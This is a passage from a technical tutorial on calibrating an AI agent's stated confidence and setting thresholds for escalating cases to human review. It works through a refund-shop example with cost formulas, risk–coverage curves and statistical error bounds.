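The shop would notice that mistake because staff would have to review every refund. The reverse mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the shop sets a threshold of 0.80 for calibrated scores, and a later software update accidentally bypasses the calibrator. The agent goes back to acting on 920 cases, and its errors rise from 72 to 176. Staff see fewer cases than before, which may look like an improvement. For an underconfident model, the effects are reversed, because adding the calibrator raises the scores and lets more answers through.

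Replacing one calibrator with another also changes how many cases clear a fixed threshold. With the refund agent's threshold at 0.74, temperature scaling turns a stated confidence of 0.90 into 0.75, and the agent acts on 800 cases. Platt scaling turns the same 0.90 into 0.73, which is below the threshold, and the agent acts on 600.

A team should therefore store the calibrator and the threshold together under one version number, and release or withdraw them together. When it changes the calibrator, what it should do with the threshold depends on where the threshold came from. If the threshold is a required probability of being right, the team should keep the number and let the decisions change, because the new scores are better estimates of that probability. If the threshold is a cutoff that the team tuned to get a certain workload, the team should convert it:

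$$t_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}}\big(g_{\text{old}}^{-1}(t_{\text{old}})\big).$$

For the refund agent, a threshold of 0.74 on temperature-scaled scores corresponds to a stated confidence of 0.890. Platt scaling maps that confidence to 0.717, so with a threshold of 0.717 on Platt-scaled scores, the agent still acts on the same 800 cases.

Rounding a converted threshold can change coverage sharply when an agent uses only a few confidence levels. Platt scaling turns the refund agent's 0.95 into 0.817. If an engineer rounds this to 0.82 and enters it as the threshold, the 300 cases scored 0.817 fall below it and coverage drops from 60% to 30%. A threshold midway between two neighbouring calibrated scores, such as 0.77, avoids the problem.

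Shen's experiments include a threshold that no score could reach. Shen chose thresholds that kept the error rate on science questions at or below 20%, then reused them on TruthfulQA, both with uncorrected scores and with scores calibrated using a separate temperature for each benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the threshold for uncorrected scores accepted 14.4% of the TruthfulQA answers, and the one for calibrated scores accepted none. This is probably because the temperature was 3.24 for the science questions but 57.8 for TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 0.99 therefore became 0.81 on the science questions and 0.52 on TruthfulQA.

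Calibration reduced the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's coverage from 99.4% to 34.8% and its error rate from 32.6% to 20.9%, close to the limit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly every answer cleared the threshold with or without calibration, and the error rate stayed at about 50%.

### Calibrators that change the order

The proof fails if two different confidences can get the same calibrated score. Isotonic regression often produces such ties, because it merges levels that appear in the wrong order. In the earlier example with ten cases at each of five levels, it merged the lowest four. A team could act on 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of the cases using the raw scores, but only 10 or 50 using the calibrated ones.

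The AUROC on those 50 cases rises from 0.54 to 0.59. In AUROC, a wrongly ordered pair of answers counts as zero and a tie counts as half, so merging the levels appears to improve the ranking even though it leaves the team fewer thresholds to choose from. If the wrong order was due to chance, the gain will disappear on new cases. The team can recover the lost thresholds by ranking tied cases by their stated confidence.

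Rounding also creates ties. A temperature of 57.8 turns the refund agent's five levels into scores between 0.502 and 0.520. Software that keeps only two decimals would reduce these to three distinct scores, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52.

Temperature scaling can reverse the confidence ranking of two cases if the model gives probabilities for several options. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowered an answer from 0.70 to 0.47 because it had three equally likely alternatives. The same temperature lowers a 0.65 answer with only one alternative to 0.58. A threshold of 0.50 then accepts the 0.65 answer and escalates the 0.70 one, which no threshold on the raw scores could do.

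Most of the evidence on whether this reordering helps comes from image classifiers. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling slightly worsened the ranking when they fitted it on separate validation images. Even when they chose the best temperature for the test images themselves, the improvement was negligible. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) covers 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and reports that temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking.

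Zhu and colleagues found larger harm from methods that improve calibration during training. One of them, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images. In one network it reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.87, because the network became less confident in its right answers, which made them harder to tell from wrong ones. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), found similar damage from many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mixup changes the model itself, so this result doesn't carry over to calibrators, but it shows that a lower ECE can come with a worse ranking.

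*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) helps explain the disagreement about temperature scaling. Cattelan and Silva tested post-hoc methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the benefit depends on the model. At least one method clearly improved the ranking for 58 of the classifiers, and none did for the other 26. The table gives a score for selective risk over all coverage levels for one model from each group. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a random one.

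| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, uncorrected | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| After temperature scaling for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| After temperature scaling for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest normalized logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The third row uses the same formula as the second, but Cattelan and Silva chose the temperature that gave the best selective performance instead of the lowest log loss. This choice more than doubled the improvement for EfficientNet.

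The last row is the paper's own method, which subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest as the score. Since that size differs from image to image, the method works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image. No threshold on the uncorrected scores brought EfficientNet's error rate below 5%, but with the new scores the model could act on 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

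Underconfident models benefited most, though Cattelan and Silva had expected the overconfident ones to. They conclude that calibration and selective prediction are separate problems, and that solving one can make the other worse. A team whose model reports probabilities for several options could therefore choose the score with the best ranking, then calibrate it with a strictly increasing calibrator, which preserves the ranking. The refund shop can't use these methods because its agent states a single number, with no logits for other options.

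### Adding information to the calibrator

The refund shop can still improve its ranking if the calibrator uses something besides the stated confidence. Suppose that half of the 300 cases at 0.95 concern damaged parcels, where the agent is right in 141 of 150, and half concern lost parcels, where it is right in 111 of 150. A calibrator that also uses the type of case would give the damaged-parcel cases 0.94 and the lost-parcel cases 0.74. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent would act on the 300 cases at 0.99 and the 150 damaged-parcel cases, and make 33 errors in total.

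That is a coverage of 45% with a selective risk of 7.3%. No threshold on the stated confidence can match it, because even the strictest useful one gives a risk of 8.0% at a coverage of 30%. A single threshold on the calibrated scores does better because it acts as two thresholds on the raw scores. Lost parcels need a stated confidence above 0.95, but damaged ones don't. Fitting a separate calibrator for each language has the same effect. Each calibrator preserves the order of cases within its language, but the order of cases from different languages can change.

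This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues, who improved the ranking by giving their calibrator features of an agent's whole run. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, too, only calibrators given richer features improved the ranking meaningfully.

A second confidence estimate can also provide the extra information. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates that a model made before and after a programming task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method they tried for that model, but an ECE of 0.44, which no other method exceeded.

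The lower estimate is better calibrated, but the higher one looks more promising for a team that will add a calibrator anyway. A calibrator can correct the higher estimate's overconfidence but can't improve the lower estimate's ranking. With 100 tasks, the difference could still be luck. The higher estimate also had a slightly better AUROC than either single estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.65), but it didn't help for Gemini 3 Pro (0.51).

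### Weak scores move towards the overall accuracy

If an agent's stated confidence barely predicts whether the agent is right, a good calibrator returns nearly the same score for every case, close to the agent's overall accuracy (the base rate). A fixed threshold then escalates almost every case if it is above the base rate and almost none if it is below.

For example, suppose the refund agent still states the same five confidences equally often and is still right 78% of the time, but its accuracy differs less between confidence levels. The table shows coverage at three thresholds after perfect calibration.

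| Differences in accuracy | AUROC | Calibrated scores | Coverage at 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.92 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Half as large | 0.61 | 0.62 to 0.85 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| A quarter as large | 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.82 | 92% | 30% | 0% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.78 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the raw scores, coverage at 0.80 would be 92% in every row, so the uncorrected agent would look equally useful in all four situations, even though its confidence contains no information in the last one.

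The programming agents are close to the bottom of this table. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a raw threshold of 0.70 would have accepted 72% of the failed patches that the three models scored under the standard review prompt. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and its reviews of finished patches had an AUROC of 0.58. If the logits of its estimates follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad patches, perfect calibration would put about 95% of the scores between 0.23 and 0.48. Almost no patches would reach a threshold of 0.80. Even with an AUROC of 0.70, the upper end of the confidence interval, only about 0.4% would.

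A better ranking could raise the share of tasks the agent acts on only to a limited extent. At most 35 of every 100 patches are right, and a calibrated threshold of 0.80 requires at least 80% of the accepted patches to be right, so the agent could act on at most 35/0.80, or about 44, of every 100 tasks.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of these estimates to 0.01, but this is weak evidence that the correction would work on new tasks. Kaddour and colleagues do not describe using separate tasks for fitting and testing. Platt scaling makes the average score equal to the accuracy on the tasks used for fitting, so if nearly all the scores are close together, the ECE on those tasks will automatically be close to zero. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated constant score of 0.35 would have an average measured ECE of about 0.04, because the number of successes varies by chance. The measured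 ECE would be 0.01 or less only about a quarter of the time.

A team may want to lower a calibrated threshold that escalates nearly everything, but doing so would let through more wrong patches. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold near 0.35 would accept half of the GPT-5.2-Codex patches, and about 60% of those would be wrong. Almost no patches were accepted at 0.80, which was the correct result, and only a better score or a better agent would raise that number.

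Recalibration can also raise low scores. The controller that Paul studied had an average confidence of 0.0014, although the agent succeeded in about 60% of its 240 runs. Paul suggested recalibrating this score, or replacing it with the gap between the estimated values of the two best configurations, but tested neither. If the score contained no information about success, Platt scaling would raise it to about 0.60 for every run, and a threshold of 0.50 would then accept all 240 runs instead of none.

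## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews

Until now, the refund shop's threshold of 0.80 has been arbitrary. The shop can calculate a threshold from the cost of acting on a wrong answer and the cost of a review. In the worked example, a wrong answer costs $50 and a review costs $10.

### Deriving the rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's answer is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $r$ the cost of a review. Acting on a right answer costs nothing extra, and for now the reviewer always finds the right answer. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$ and escalating costs $r$, so the agent should act when

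$$(1-p)L \leq r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \geq 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

With the shop's costs, the threshold is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is wrong one time in five, so acting on it costs $10 on average, the same as a review. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold at 0.80. If a review costs at least as much as a mistake, the threshold is zero or lower and the agent should always act.

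This rule is a special case of the formula that Elkan (2001) gives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a well-known bank loan data set came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal.

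The shop would make the same mistake if it counted the $10 cost of reviewing a right answer but not the $10 cost of reviewing a wrong one, reasoning that the second review was worthwhile. The calculation already includes the benefit of preventing a mistake, as the $50 the shop doesn't lose. Counting that benefit twice would raise the threshold to 50/(50 + 10), or 0.83. The calculation leaves out the refund because the shop owes a justified refund whoever approves it.

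### What each policy costs

The next table compares the two actions at each of the agent's confidence levels. A review costs $10 at every level.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated score | Cases | Expected cost of acting, per case | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 300 | $4.00 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 300 | $8.00 | Act |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 200 | $14.00 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 120 | $20.00 | Review |
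| 0.60 | 0.45 | 80 | $27.50 | Review |

Over all 1,000 cases, the simplest policies have the following costs.

| Policy | Errors | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 220 | 0 | $11,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Threshold 0.80 on raw scores | 176 | 80 | $9,600 |
| Threshold 0.80 on calibrated scores | 72 | 400 | $7,600 |

Compared with reviewing everything, the agent saves the shop only $400 with raw scores but $2,400 with calibrated scores. The last row assumes that the calibrated scores equal the true accuracies, so the saving on new cases would probably be a little smaller.

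No other rule that uses only the stated confidence can beat $7,600. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for decisions of this kind. A threshold of 0.95 on the raw scores does equally well because it accepts the same 600 cases, but to find that threshold the shop needs the same labelled cases that it needs for calibration.

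The $2,400 saving comes entirely from the ranking, because if every answer scored 0.78, the best policy would be to escalate them all, which would cost $10,000. A perfect ranking would send only the 220 wrong answers to staff, which would cost $2,200.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer is right with probability $q$. Escalating a case then costs $r$ for the review plus an expected $(1-q)L$ for the reviewer's own mistakes. The agent should act when

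$$(1-p)L \leq r + (1-q)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \geq q - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, each escalation costs $12.50 and the shop's threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The agent still acts on the same 600 cases, but the total cost rises to $8,600. Escalating every case would cost $12,500, more than letting the agent handle them all alone. If the reviewer is right 92% of the time or less, the agent should also act on the 200 cases with a calibrated score of 0.72.

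The formula treats $q$ as the same for every case, but cases that are hard for the agent are often hard for the reviewer too. In a programming test in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a larger model solved 96% of the tasks that a smaller model had solved, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the smaller model had failed. The larger model's overall success rate of 81% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the smaller model's mistakes it would fix. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this problem by defining the human's preference as the right answer.

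When staff check the agent's answer instead of working out their own, a more useful number is the share of mistakes they catch. Call it $d$, and suppose they never overturn a right answer. A review then prevents an expected loss of $(1-p)dL$, and it is worth its cost only if that exceeds $r$. The threshold becomes

$$1 - \frac{r}{dL}.$$

The threshold is 0.75 if staff catch 80% of the mistakes and 0.60 if they catch half. The shop can estimate $d$ by adding cases with known mistakes to the review queue. It should do this under normal working conditions, since staff who know about the test will probably read more carefully.

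### What miscalibration costs

A score causes a loss only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss in dollars is $L$ times the distance between the case's true chance of being right and the threshold. For the refund agent at a raw threshold of 0.80, the earlier figure of 0.040 per case becomes $2, which accounts for the $2,000 difference between raw and calibrated scores.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this calculation on six pretrained text models and 14 hate-speech data sets, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. It explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved the decisions, while the ECE was almost unrelated to the improvement. The models were ordinary classifiers rather than agents stating their confidence, but the formula doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

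#### A constant bias

With a constant bias $\mu$, the effective threshold is $1 - r/L - \mu$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the bias grows, and their proof also gives the size of the increase. A bias of 0.10 affects the cases whose true chance of being right is within 0.10 of the threshold on one side. Those at the threshold cost nothing extra, and those farthest from it cost $0.10L$, so the average is about half of that. In general,

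$$\text{extra cost per case} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f L \mu^2,$$

where $f$ is the density of cases near the threshold. If the chances of being right were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a bias of 0.10 would cost the shop $0.50 per case and a bias of 0.20 would cost $2.00. Doubling the bias quadruples the cost, so removing a large bias is worth much more than perfecting a score that is already nearly right.

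The direction of the bias can matter more than its size. If the refund agent's calibrated scores were all 0.07 too high, no case would cross the threshold of 0.80, and the bias would cost nothing. If they were 0.05 too low, the 300 cases at 0.84 would score 0.79 instead, and reviewing them would cost an extra $600. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) therefore ask which threshold is best when a team knows only an upper limit on the miscalibration.

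A crude correction can be enough when the agent uses only one threshold. Subtracting the agent's average overconfidence, 0.126, from every raw score turns 0.95 into 0.824 and 0.90 into 0.774. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent then acts on the right 600 cases, although most of the corrected scores are still inaccurate.

#### Shaikh's bound

Real errors vary from case to case. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh proves a limit that covers any pattern of errors. Let $B$ be the true chance that an answer is right, given everything the system has observed, and $\hat{B}$ the score it uses. At the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same,

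$$\text{extra cost per case} \leq L\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert B - \hat{B} \rvert.$$

Extra cost arises only if $B$ and $\hat{B}$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold. It then equals $L$ times the distance from $B$ to the threshold, which is at most $L|B - \hat{B}|$ because the threshold lies between them.

Shaikh claimed this limit for every threshold in an earlier draft of the paper, but has withdrawn the claim and gives a counterexample. A mistake costs 1, escalation costs 0.15 and the stronger model is right 90% of the time, so the break-even threshold is 0.75, but the team uses 0.50. An answer with a true chance of 0.49 of being right gets a score of 0.51, so the software acts on it. The expected cost is 0.51 for acting and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 for escalating. The difference of 0.26 is thirteen times the supposed limit of 0.02.

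The corrected version for other thresholds adds a second term, which is the difference in cost between the two actions at the threshold multiplied by the chance that $B$ and $\hat{B}$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold. In the counterexample, the limit becomes 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27. A tiny calibration error can therefore lead to a large loss if the threshold doesn't match the costs.

The limit can also be far above the actual extra cost. If stated confidence is the only information available, the refund agent's mean belief error is 0.126. The limit is then $6.30 per case, or $6,300 in total, while the actual extra cost is $2,000.

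Shaikh also connects the limit to the Brier score (BS):

$$\text{extra cost per case} \leq L\sqrt{\text{BS}(\hat{B}) - \text{BS}(B)}.$$

For the refund agent, the difference in Brier scores is 0.018, which gives a limit of about $6,700. A team usually doesn't know the Brier score of the true chances, but the available information fixes that score. Anything that reduces the measured Brier score therefore lowers the limit.

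The ECE gives no such assurance, since it is zero for the constant score of 0.78, which costs $2,400 more than the best policy.

A single fixed threshold can compensate for miscalibrated scores. For the refund agent, a raw threshold of 0.95 does so completely. Shaikh concludes that teams should improve calibration before they tune thresholds because a threshold can't compensate for miscalibration, which is too strong for a single fixed threshold. However, no threshold can separate a confident mistake from a right answer with the same score.

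### When costs differ from case to case

A wrong decision about a $20 order usually costs less than one about an $800 order. Suppose half the cases at each confidence level have an $L$ of $20 and the other half $80. The average is still $50, and a fixed threshold of 0.80 still costs $7,600. But the rule gives a threshold of 0.50 for the cheap cases and 0.875 for the expensive ones. With these thresholds, the agent acts on 460 of the 500 cheap cases and 150 of the 500 expensive ones, and the total cost falls to $6,620.

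The shop's software can compare $(1-\hat{s})L$ with $r$ for each case, where $\hat{s}$ is the calibrated score and $L$ depends on the order, so the shop doesn't need a list of thresholds. A cutoff tuned on raw scores would work for only one value of $L$.

In Elkan's credit card example, a bank gains 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate payment and loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be.

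The cost of a mistake may also be unknown when the software has to decide. Elkan's note *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) points to methods that estimate each case's cost as well as its probability. For refunds, the order value is probably a good first estimate of that cost. The shop should check whether the agent is less accurate on expensive orders, because a calibrator that ignores order value would then score those orders too high.

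### When the number of reviews is fixed

The rule sends 400 of the 1,000 cases to staff. If they have time for only 200, the shop should send them the 200 with the lowest scores. Those cases contain 92 mistakes, which leaves 128 among the cases the agent handles. The total cost is 128 × $50 + 200 × $10 = $8,400.

Only the ranking matters here, so a calibrator that preserves it has no effect. In 1957, Chow covered both this case and a version that minimizes expected cost, with fixed weights for errors and rejections.

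Calibrated scores are still useful for deciding how much review capacity to buy. The next 200 cases in the ranking have a score of 0.72, so reviewing each one costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of $14. Paying for these 200 reviews would save an expected $800 after their cost. A further 300 reviews would lose money, because each would prevent an expected loss of only $8. But if staff are on a fixed salary and would otherwise be idle, the extra cost of a review is close to zero, and they may as well review those 300 cases too.

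With a fixed threshold, the number of reviews varies from day to day. Suppose the shop gets 100 messages a day, has time for 20 reviews and sets a threshold that escalates 20% of cases on average. If cases arrive independently, more than 20 will need a review on about 44% of days. On those days, the shop has to let through the best-scoring cases in the queue or make customers wait, unless it has kept some staff time in reserve.

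### When cases with the same score have different accuracy

A calibrated score is an average over all the cases that receive it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6. Of the patients with that score, 60% have cancer, but half the group might all have it while only 20% of the other half do. The grouping loss measures this variation and is the part of the refinement loss that a more informative score could remove. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score.

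Hidden variation in accuracy makes escalation more expensive only if some groups of cases fall above the threshold and others below it. In the earlier example with two kinds of parcel, the agent's 300 answers at 0.95 were right in 94% of the damaged-parcel cases and 74% of the lost-parcel cases. All 300 share a calibrated score of 0.84, so the agent acts on all of them. Acting on a lost-parcel case costs $13 on average, and sending those 150 cases to staff would save $450, reducing the total to $7,150. If the 300 answers at 0.99 were right in 100% of one group and 84% of the other, the hidden variation would add no cost, because the shop should act on both groups.

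Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits on this cost from the calibrated score $c$, the threshold $t$ and the variance $v$ of the true probabilities. For a score above the threshold, the extra cost per case lies between

$$L\max\{0,\; v - (1-c)(c-t)\} \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}L\left(\sqrt{v + (c-t)^2} - \lvert c-t \rvert\right).$$

For the two kinds of parcel, $v$ is 0.01, which gives a range of $0.18 to $1.69 per case. The actual figure is $1.50. The same variance can cost more when the score is closer to the threshold, so a team should look for hidden groups there first.

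A team can't observe each case's true probability, so *Beyond calibration* estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss. A decision tree splits cases with similar scores into groups and compares the groups' accuracy on separate data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found clear grouping loss when image models classified paintings, toys and origami, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A text model showed it only on topics missing from its fine-tuning data. Isotonic regression fixed the average calibration in these tests but did not remove the grouping loss.

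Language models have the same problem. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by comparing repeated answers. The reliability diagram for all the answers was close to the diagonal, but calibration was satisfactory only for some groups, such as American and French people, and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibrating each group separately improved the Brier score and reduced the grouping loss.

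Another way to treat groups differently is to give each its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate one for each class. For the refund shop, separate calibrators for damaged and lost parcels are easier to maintain than separate thresholds on raw confidence, because both groups can then share one threshold, which is the only number to update when $L$ or $r$ changes.

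In the hate-speech experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved decisions more than any other calibrator, including newer and more complicated ones. Methods that used the text as well as the score, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer, improved decisions further, though some needed far more computing time. A team that already has a reasonable calibrator will therefore probably gain more from using the text than from trying to improve the calibrator.

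### Estimating the cost of a mistake

Most published work takes $L$ as given. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation. Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave the estimate to experts or, for hate speech, to the platform, which must weigh damage to its reputation against the loss of content and users. Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money. The costs must share a unit because the rule divides one by the other.

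To estimate $L$, the refund shop can start with the 220 wrong answers its staff have already identified. For an overpayment, the cost is the excess that the shop can't recover. For a wrongly refused refund, it includes the time spent on the complaint, any compensation and the value of customers who leave. The value of lost customers is largely guesswork, and rare, expensive mistakes can dominate the average. A single $5,000 mistake among the 220 would add about $23 to $L$.

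Managers can check an estimate of what a mistake costs by working backwards from a threshold they find acceptable. If a review costs $10, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, or $200, and a threshold of 0.99 implies $1,000. If the implied cost seems absurdly high, the threshold is too high.

The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. The table shows how many of the 1,000 cases the refund agent should handle for different values of $L$, assuming the reviewer makes no errors.

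| Cost of a mistake | Cases the agent handles |
|---|---|
| Below $18 | 1,000 |
| $18 to $25 | 920 |
| $25 to $36 | 800 |
| $36 to $62 | 600 |
| $63 to $125 | 300 |
| Above $125 | 0 |

Any estimate of the cost of an error from $36 to $62 leads to the same decisions as the true $50, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two changes them. If the shop estimates $100, its threshold rises to 0.90, the agent handles 300 cases and the actual cost is $8,200, which is $600 above the minimum. If it estimates $25, the threshold falls to 0.60. The 120 cases with a score of exactly 0.60 meet that threshold, so the agent handles 920 cases and the actual cost is $9,600. With an estimate of $26, those 120 cases would go to staff and the actual cost would be $8,400.

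Underestimating $L$ is usually worse than overestimating it. Using half the true value lowers the threshold by $r/L$, while using double the true value raises it by only half as much. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the extra cost grows with the square of the shift, so halving $L$ costs about four times as much as doubling it. With the even spread from 0.5 to 1, halving would cost the shop an extra $2.00 per case, compared with $0.50 for doubling.

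A shop that is unsure of $L$ should therefore lean towards the higher estimate, unless many of its cases lie just above the threshold or its staff have no time for more reviews. If nobody can agree on even a rough range for $L$, the shop can set a limit on the error rate instead.

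## Setting the threshold from an error limit, with a statistical guarantee

A shop that can't put a price on a mistake may still be able to say what error rate it will tolerate. For example, it might require that at most 20% of the refund decisions the agent makes alone are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer such limits because meaningful costs are often hard to find, such as the cost of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver.

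### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. Each threshold gives one point, so the refund agent's curve has five points. The last column of the table gives the error rate among only the cases that each threshold adds to those in the row above.

| Lowest stated confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Error rate among added cases |
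|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 24 | 8.0% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 72 | 12.0% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 128 | 16.0% | 28% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 176 | 19.1% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 220 | 22.0% | 55% |

The simplest way to apply an error limit is to pick the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk within the limit. With a limit of 20%, the agent acts on every case with a stated confidence of 0.80 or more. That covers 920 cases, with an error rate of 19.1%. The shop doesn't need a calibrator for this, because a strictly increasing calibrator changes the threshold values but not which cases fall above them, so the curve stays the same.

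### Two meanings of 80%

The cost rule also gave a figure of 80%, but it accepted only 600 cases because it requires each accepted case to be at least 80% likely to be right. The error limit requires only that accepted cases average at least 80%. The 600 best cases have an error rate of 12%, so another 320 can be accepted without exceeding the limit, even though 32.5% of those are wrong.

At the shop's costs, acting on those 320 cases costs $2,000 more than reviewing them. An average limit can also have a perverse effect when the agent improves. If the agent stopped making mistakes at a confidence of 0.99, its overall error rate would fall to 19.6%. The limit would then allow it to act on every case, including the 80 at 0.60, where it is wrong more than half the time.

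A team that writes "80% accuracy" into its requirements should therefore say whether it means an average or a minimum for each case. An average is the natural choice if a contract or regulator sets a maximum error rate, but a minimum for each case makes more sense if every mistake costs money.

Some methods instead limit the share of all cases in which the agent acts and is wrong. For the refund agent, this share is 17.6% when it acts on 920 cases and 7.2% when it acts on 600. An agent can meet such a limit by acting rarely, even if it is often wrong when it does act.

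### Why an observed error rate is not a guarantee

The 19.1% comes from one sample. If the agent's true error rate at that threshold were 21%, about one sample in four would still have an error rate of 20% or less. Picking the lowest threshold that passes makes this problem worse, because it tends to select thresholds that passed by luck.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this uncertainty. With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted cases, the upper bound $b$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

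$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the true error rate were above $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would be less than 5%. Statistical software computes $b$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases.

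For 72 errors in 600 cases, the bound is 14.4%. The table gives two bounds for each of the five thresholds, one for a threshold chosen in advance and one corrected for trying all five.

| Lowest stated confidence accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Bound, one threshold | Bound, corrected for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24 of 300 | 8.0% | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| 0.95 | 72 of 600 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
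| 0.90 | 128 of 800 | 16.0% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| 0.80 | 176 of 920 | 19.1% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| 0.60 | 220 of 1,000 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 25.2% |

With a limit of 20%, the threshold that accepts 920 cases now fails, so the shop has to use one that accepts 800. With the guarantee, the shop therefore automates 120 fewer cases.

The choice of bound also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers both Clopper–Pearson and the simpler Hoeffding bound, and notes that Clopper–Pearson is often less conservative when the model accepts few cases. For 128 errors in 800 cases, the Hoeffding bound is 20.3%, so the shop would have to drop to 600 cases.

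### Trying several thresholds

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the shop computes five bounds and picks the most convenient, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so each of the five bounds has to hold with 99% confidence. This raises the bound for 72 errors in 600 cases from 14.4% to 15.4%. The shop still gets 800 cases under a 20% limit, but under a 15% limit it gets 300 instead of 600.

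The correction is larger when scores are continuous and every case could supply its own threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to test fewer thresholds. Their algorithm sorts the cases by confidence, computes the bound at the middle case, and moves to a looser threshold if the bound is within the error limit or a stricter one if it isn't. A thousand cases take ten steps, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by ten instead of a thousand.

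They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They chose the thresholds on about 5,000 images, with $\delta$ set to 0.001, and tested them on another 5,000. With an error limit of 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 2%, it accepted 84.7% and got 1.5% wrong.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a general problem of hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds the limit, and the team may use any threshold for which it can reject that hypothesis. Both the Bonferroni correction and fixed-sequence testing control the chance of a false rejection. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the strictest threshold, tests each one in turn at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first hypothesis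 it cannot reject.

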